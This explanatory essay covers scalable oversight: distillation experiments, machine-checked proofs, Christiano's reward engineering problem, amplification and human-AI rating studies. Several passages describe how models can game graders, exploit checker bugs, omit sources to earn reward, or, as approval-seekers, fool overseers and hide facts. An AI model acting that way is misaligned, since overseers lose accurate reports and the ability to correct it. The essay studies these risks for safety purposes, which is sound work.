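Ordinary distillation still helped a good deal despite these faults. Ignoring the markers accounted for most of the further gain, and the last point of that gain may be noise, since two of the five sets contain only 30 problems each. Comparing several tokens made a bigger difference when the student alternated between learning maths and a household task. Its maths accuracy was 41.7%, compared with 34.8% for ordinary distillation.

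Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the claim more directly in *Correcting or Continuing?*. They restricted training to competition maths problems that the student was failing, and tried five forms of distillation. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the student's divergence from the teacher kept falling during training. This is over-optimisation by the definition used for reward models, because the training measure improved while real quality got worse.

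The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when the training wasn't concentrated on failures. One likely reason for the difference is that once a student makes a mistake, such as not carrying the ten, the teacher also predicts the wrong answer that follows from it. On problems the student usually gets wrong, a large share of the ratings may therefore reward it for continuing its own mistakes.

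Distilling from a better teacher doesn't necessarily improve the student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it towards its own earlier version. As one would expect, it lost almost all of its gains. They then used a larger teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, and the student got worse by about as much. It had become more like the higher-scoring teacher, but the way of reasoning it copied worked less well for a model of its size.

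The same study found that the teacher's ratings became less reliable further into an answer. Training became unstable at the later tokens first, and the instability then spread back to earlier ones. Token-by-token ratings seem most useful for long answers, since a single pass or fail gives so little information about them, but the ratings are also least reliable in long answers.

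## What can an overseer do when the model is better at the task?

An overseer who can't do a task can't demonstrate it, but may still be able to check a model's answer. For example, an overseer might fail to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051. They then can't write a demonstration or a full correction, because either would have to contain the answer. But if a model suggests 83 and 97, they can confirm that it is right with one multiplication.

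An overseer can't demonstrate a solution it can't find, but it can reward one that it recognises as correct. Suppose an overseer can solve 10% of a set of problems but always recognises a correct solution, and each of the model's attempts at any problem has a 30% chance of being correct. The overseer can demonstrate solutions to only a tenth of the problems. But if the model tries each problem eight times, the chance that the overseer has at least one correct solution to reward is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, for each problem. A model can still make fewer mistakes than the overseer whose demonstrations it learned from, but avoiding some of the overseer's mistakes is easier than finding a move that the overseer would never have thought of.

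### Proofs that a machine can check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge made it with the company's model Claude over months of expert-guided work. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. No paper came with it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about ten years of full-time work to read at five minutes a page.

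No person had been able to demonstrate a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but grading the Lean proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that the proof was valid. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent program took just over three minutes to check the proof on a large computer and that a second took 28 minutes.

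Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which some 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to put it into Lean. The people who wrote the formal statement, which is only a few lines long, had to specify the question but not the answer. The article describes this as the part of the work that people must still do.

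A checker used as a reward has to withstand a model trained to pass it. Such a model might exploit a bug or prove an easier statement that looks like the right one. The Lean and Mathlib communities guarded against both by comparing the statements with two separate tools and using several checkers, two of which have been proven unable to accept a false proof. They also ran the checks on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

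Even a perfect checker grades only the properties it was built to check. As Torres notes, the checks establish that the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof he received for a related fluid problem "the most horrendous I have ever read". A developer who wants readable proofs needs a separate grader for readability. A model, or a person guiding it, also still has to find the proof.

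### Scores for the teacher, denser feedback for the student

When a reliable check exists but checked problems are scarce, developers have to decide which model to train on them. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, recommend starting with a large model, which is more likely to find better answers. It can then teach a smaller one. They call this moving from sparse reward (one score for a whole answer) to dense supervision (a signal for every token). Their method works as follows:

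1. Train a large teacher model on the checked problems with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at each problem.
2. Have the teacher answer the problems, and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.
3. Have the student write its own answers, and train it on the teacher's ratings of each token (on-policy distillation).
4. Optionally, train the student with GRPO on checked problems that nobody has used yet.

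The second step is a warm-up. Without it, the small untrained student's text would differ so much from the improved teacher's that a few tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability would dominate the ratings in step 3.

The researchers tested this on maths problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The table shows the student's accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.

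| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student, no teacher | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Steps 2 and 3, with a teacher that skipped step 1 | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 76.0% | 22.4% |
| Steps 1 and 3 | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| Steps 1, 2 and 3 | 79.3% | 25.2% |

Without reinforcement learning, the larger teacher produced a worse student than GRPO alone did. The ranking was the same in a different family of models, where an 8-billion-parameter student scored 55.4% with a 70-billion-parameter teacher that hadn't had reinforcement learning, 59.8% with GRPO alone, and 62.1% with the same teacher after reinforcement learning. On two sets of programming problems, the method beat running GRPO on the student by 3.3 and 3.8 points.

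Scores helped the student more once it had been taught. In another test, Sang and colleagues used half the problems for the first three steps, after which the student scored 75.4% on MATH-500. GRPO on the other half raised this to 78.5%, while further training on the problems it had already seen raised it to 75.7%.

The warm-up's contribution is uncertain, because it added less than 2 points on MATH-500 and each score has a standard error of nearly 1 point. The comparison also uses the same number of checked problems but not the same amount of computing, since training an 8-billion-parameter teacher takes more. Still, the experiment shows a way past the ceiling on demonstrations, because a model that has improved through scores can demonstrate things its overseer couldn't. Such a model could also pass on any trick it had learned for fooling the grader, but the experiment is a poor test of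 that risk because its tasks had automatic checks.

### When the overseer can't judge the answer either

In business strategy and most scientific advice, no tool can verify an answer the way a proof checker verifies a proof, and an overseer may be unable to produce the right answer or to recognise it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on difficult questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the majority answer from several people was right 12.5% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the model. On a test of spotting deceptive behaviour by AI agents, people scored 42.2% and the model 57.8%. The participants weren't experts, but the model was also much weaker than the best current ones.

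Grading in this situation can do harm. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and the overseer approves 50% of its right answers but 60% of its wrong ones, because the wrong ones are slightly more persuasive. Then only 26% of the approved answers are right, and training on these approvals would make the model less accurate.

### What a smarter overseer might still miss

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano showed that grading can be difficult even for an overseer who is smarter than the model. He asked how to turn such an overseer's judgement into a reward that the model can maximise only by making good decisions, and called this the reward engineering problem. The three basic approaches all have problems.

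With direct supervision, the overseer grades what the model does. Suppose the model is asked to draw an original picture but copies an existing one with a few changes. The model had to look at only one picture, but the overseer may have to search every existing picture to rule out copying. The overseer is cleverer but knows less about this drawing, because the overseer sees only the result and not how the model made it.

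One option is to show the overseer how the model produced its work. For example, if a record shows which pictures the model looked at, the overseer can check whether it copied one of them. But the model may have memorised a picture during training, in which case the record won't include it. Christiano therefore suggests also training the model to explain its work, for instance by pointing out similar pictures. If a copied picture earns 8 points when the overseer believes it is original and 2 when the model names the source, training on that score alone teaches the model to leave the source out. The explanation therefore needs its own reward, based on how much it helps the overseer.

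In the second approach, imitation, the model copies the overseer. Suppose the overseer stacks blocks quickly, and the tower stays up 99% of the time. The model is clumsier, and its towers always fall when it works at that speed. It should stack slowly, but the overseer never does, so the model has no slow demonstrations to copy. The overseer could work in a way that suits the model, but that may be harder than doing the task, because it requires knowing what the model can do. Christiano proposed training another model to distinguish the overseer's behavior from the model's, and using its output to help the overseer act more like the model, but he was unsure whether this would work.

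The third approach infers the overseer's goals from their behaviour and rewards the model for pursuing them. An overseer who always builds perfect towers never reveals whether a tall, shaky tower is better than a short, stable one. Querying the overseer can help, but it requires assumptions about how their answers relate to what they want. A learner that infers a reward for each kind of behaviour has in effect built a grader, which can miss the copied picture just as the overseer did. For this reason, Christiano thought direct supervision was more promising than inferring goals, unless someone solves that problem. In practice, this makes it important to find out what information the model had when it acted.

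### Copying an assisted overseer or seeking its approval

When the model is better at the task, developers don't have the smarter overseer that Christiano assumed. Amplification is meant to create one by giving a person AI helpers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* proposes that people demonstrate how to split a task into simpler ones, instead of demonstrating or grading the whole task. Someone who can't plan a city's transport system may still be able to ask useful questions about cost, demand and construction, then combine the answers.

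Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses Amp(M) to mean a person who answers a question with help from a model M. In the copying version, M learns to give the answers that Amp(M) gives. The person then has better helpers, and the process repeats. Suppose the first model can do an hour of a person's work, and the person spends an hour on each question and asks the model three other questions. Together they do 4 hours' worth of work. Once the model can match that, the next round produces 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 hours' worth, and the one after that 40. This assumes the work splits cleanly and the model copies perfectly.

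In the other version, M is trained to win the approval of Amp(M). Hubinger argues that copying is easier to trust because we know where perfect copying would lead in theory, which is an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Developers can choose and instruct those people. With perfect approval-seeking, the tree would also have models trained to win approval between the people. These models have an incentive to fool the person, hide facts or obscure their own workings, which makes the whole system's behavior much harder to predict.

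The person could instead write an answer first and approve of the model's answer only as far as it matches. In theory, this trains the model to copy the person, but only if reading the model's answer doesn't sway the person's judgment of the match.

Approval has one clear advantage, which Hubinger accepts. If people recognise good ideas better than they produce them, a model that seeks approval can offer ideas that no person would have had. A tree of people can solve only problems that people know how to split up, and it may fail at problems that need sudden insight. But approval can also reward convincing ideas that turn out to be useless, and the approval version will look better than it is if people take years to find that out.

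Christiano and the research organisation Ought came to favour approval over imitation. By one second-hand account, a major reason was that the assisted overseer may become too capable for the model to copy exactly, and a rough copy can be much worse than the original. For example, a robot that copies the movements for picking up a glass may miss the glass because of small errors. Christiano has also argued that exactly imitating an expert is often harder than solving the expert's problem. He has argued too that, under either method, developers need overseers who understand what the model did, so copying doesn't avoid the hardest part. A more practical reason was that experiments with people are easier to run with approval.

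Defenders of copying replied that the overseer could give simpler answers at first and harder ones as the model improves, as a teacher does with a child. Christiano may also have changed position less than this suggests. In a comment on *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019), Christiano wrote that descriptions of the scheme had usually named reinforcement learning as the intended training method.

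William_S argues that the two versions are more alike than they seem. If the person being copied may search through all possible answers for the one they approve of most, then with perfect training and unlimited computing, both versions give that answer. Rohin Shah and Wei Dai objected that this is no longer copying. If a person deliberately limits their search because a wide one might turn up something harmful, a faithful copy should limit its search too.

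Their objection matters because much of the safety of copying comes from that restraint. Suppose one possible answer in 10,000 would fool the overseer. A person who considers ten answers has about a 0.1% chance of coming across one, while a training run that samples 100,000 will almost certainly find some and reward them. William_S agreed that both versions carry this danger, and hoped that the overseer could check more thoroughly as the number of answers grew. Neither side had tested its case on capable models. Later evidence that people approve of more wrong answers after RLHF supports the worry about approval, but the limits of copying are just as real if nobody can split up the task.

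### What AI help does for human raters

Recent experiments have tested a simpler form of assistance, in which a model helps a person rate an answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI rater judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

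The researchers then gave different groups of people different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages worked best. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right, at about 85%, but did worse than people with no help when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments made little difference in either case.

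The combined system reached 91.3% when raters saw the evidence and several people rated each sentence. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since people could take part more than once. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved so much that the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), combining people and models helps only if they make different mistakes and there is a way to tell which to trust. Xu and colleagues found that both conditions were largely unmet. Across eight sets of questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. Dividing the questions between them by confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. People were right where the model was wrong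 on 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect division would have reached only about 78%.

The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions it had answered incorrectly, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. If the overseer mostly adopts the model's suggestions, assisted corrections give the model little new information.

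Splitting questions into parts, as in amplification, had mixed results. The model divided each question, people answered the parts it was unsure of, and the model combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but didn't change on any of the three deception-detection tests. The parts covered what a conversation was about but left out whether the speaker was being deceptive. The samples were small, with only 122 test questions in all, but the failure is troubling because overseers particularly need to catch deception.

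Help from an AI assistant worked better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court rulings against defendants who don't respond to a lawsuit. Without help, people did worse than the assistant on every legal requirement they checked. With its help, they did better than the assistant on most requirements. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some. People are probably better at checking a requirement against a court file than at answering an exam question in a field they have never studied.

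AI can also make it easier to find out what people want, which is the task of Christiano's third approach. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe a process in which selected people discuss a series of questions, a model turns their answers into principles with examples of how it would apply them, and the people criticise the draft. They argue that people will always have a role in this, because an action can't reflect human values if no human would endorse it even after careful thought.

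One critic replied that people contradict themselves and change their answers with the wording of the question. A sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, which would make the meeting unnecessary. Bridgers and colleagues answered that someone would first have to show that the predictions were accurate, and that this requires asking people.
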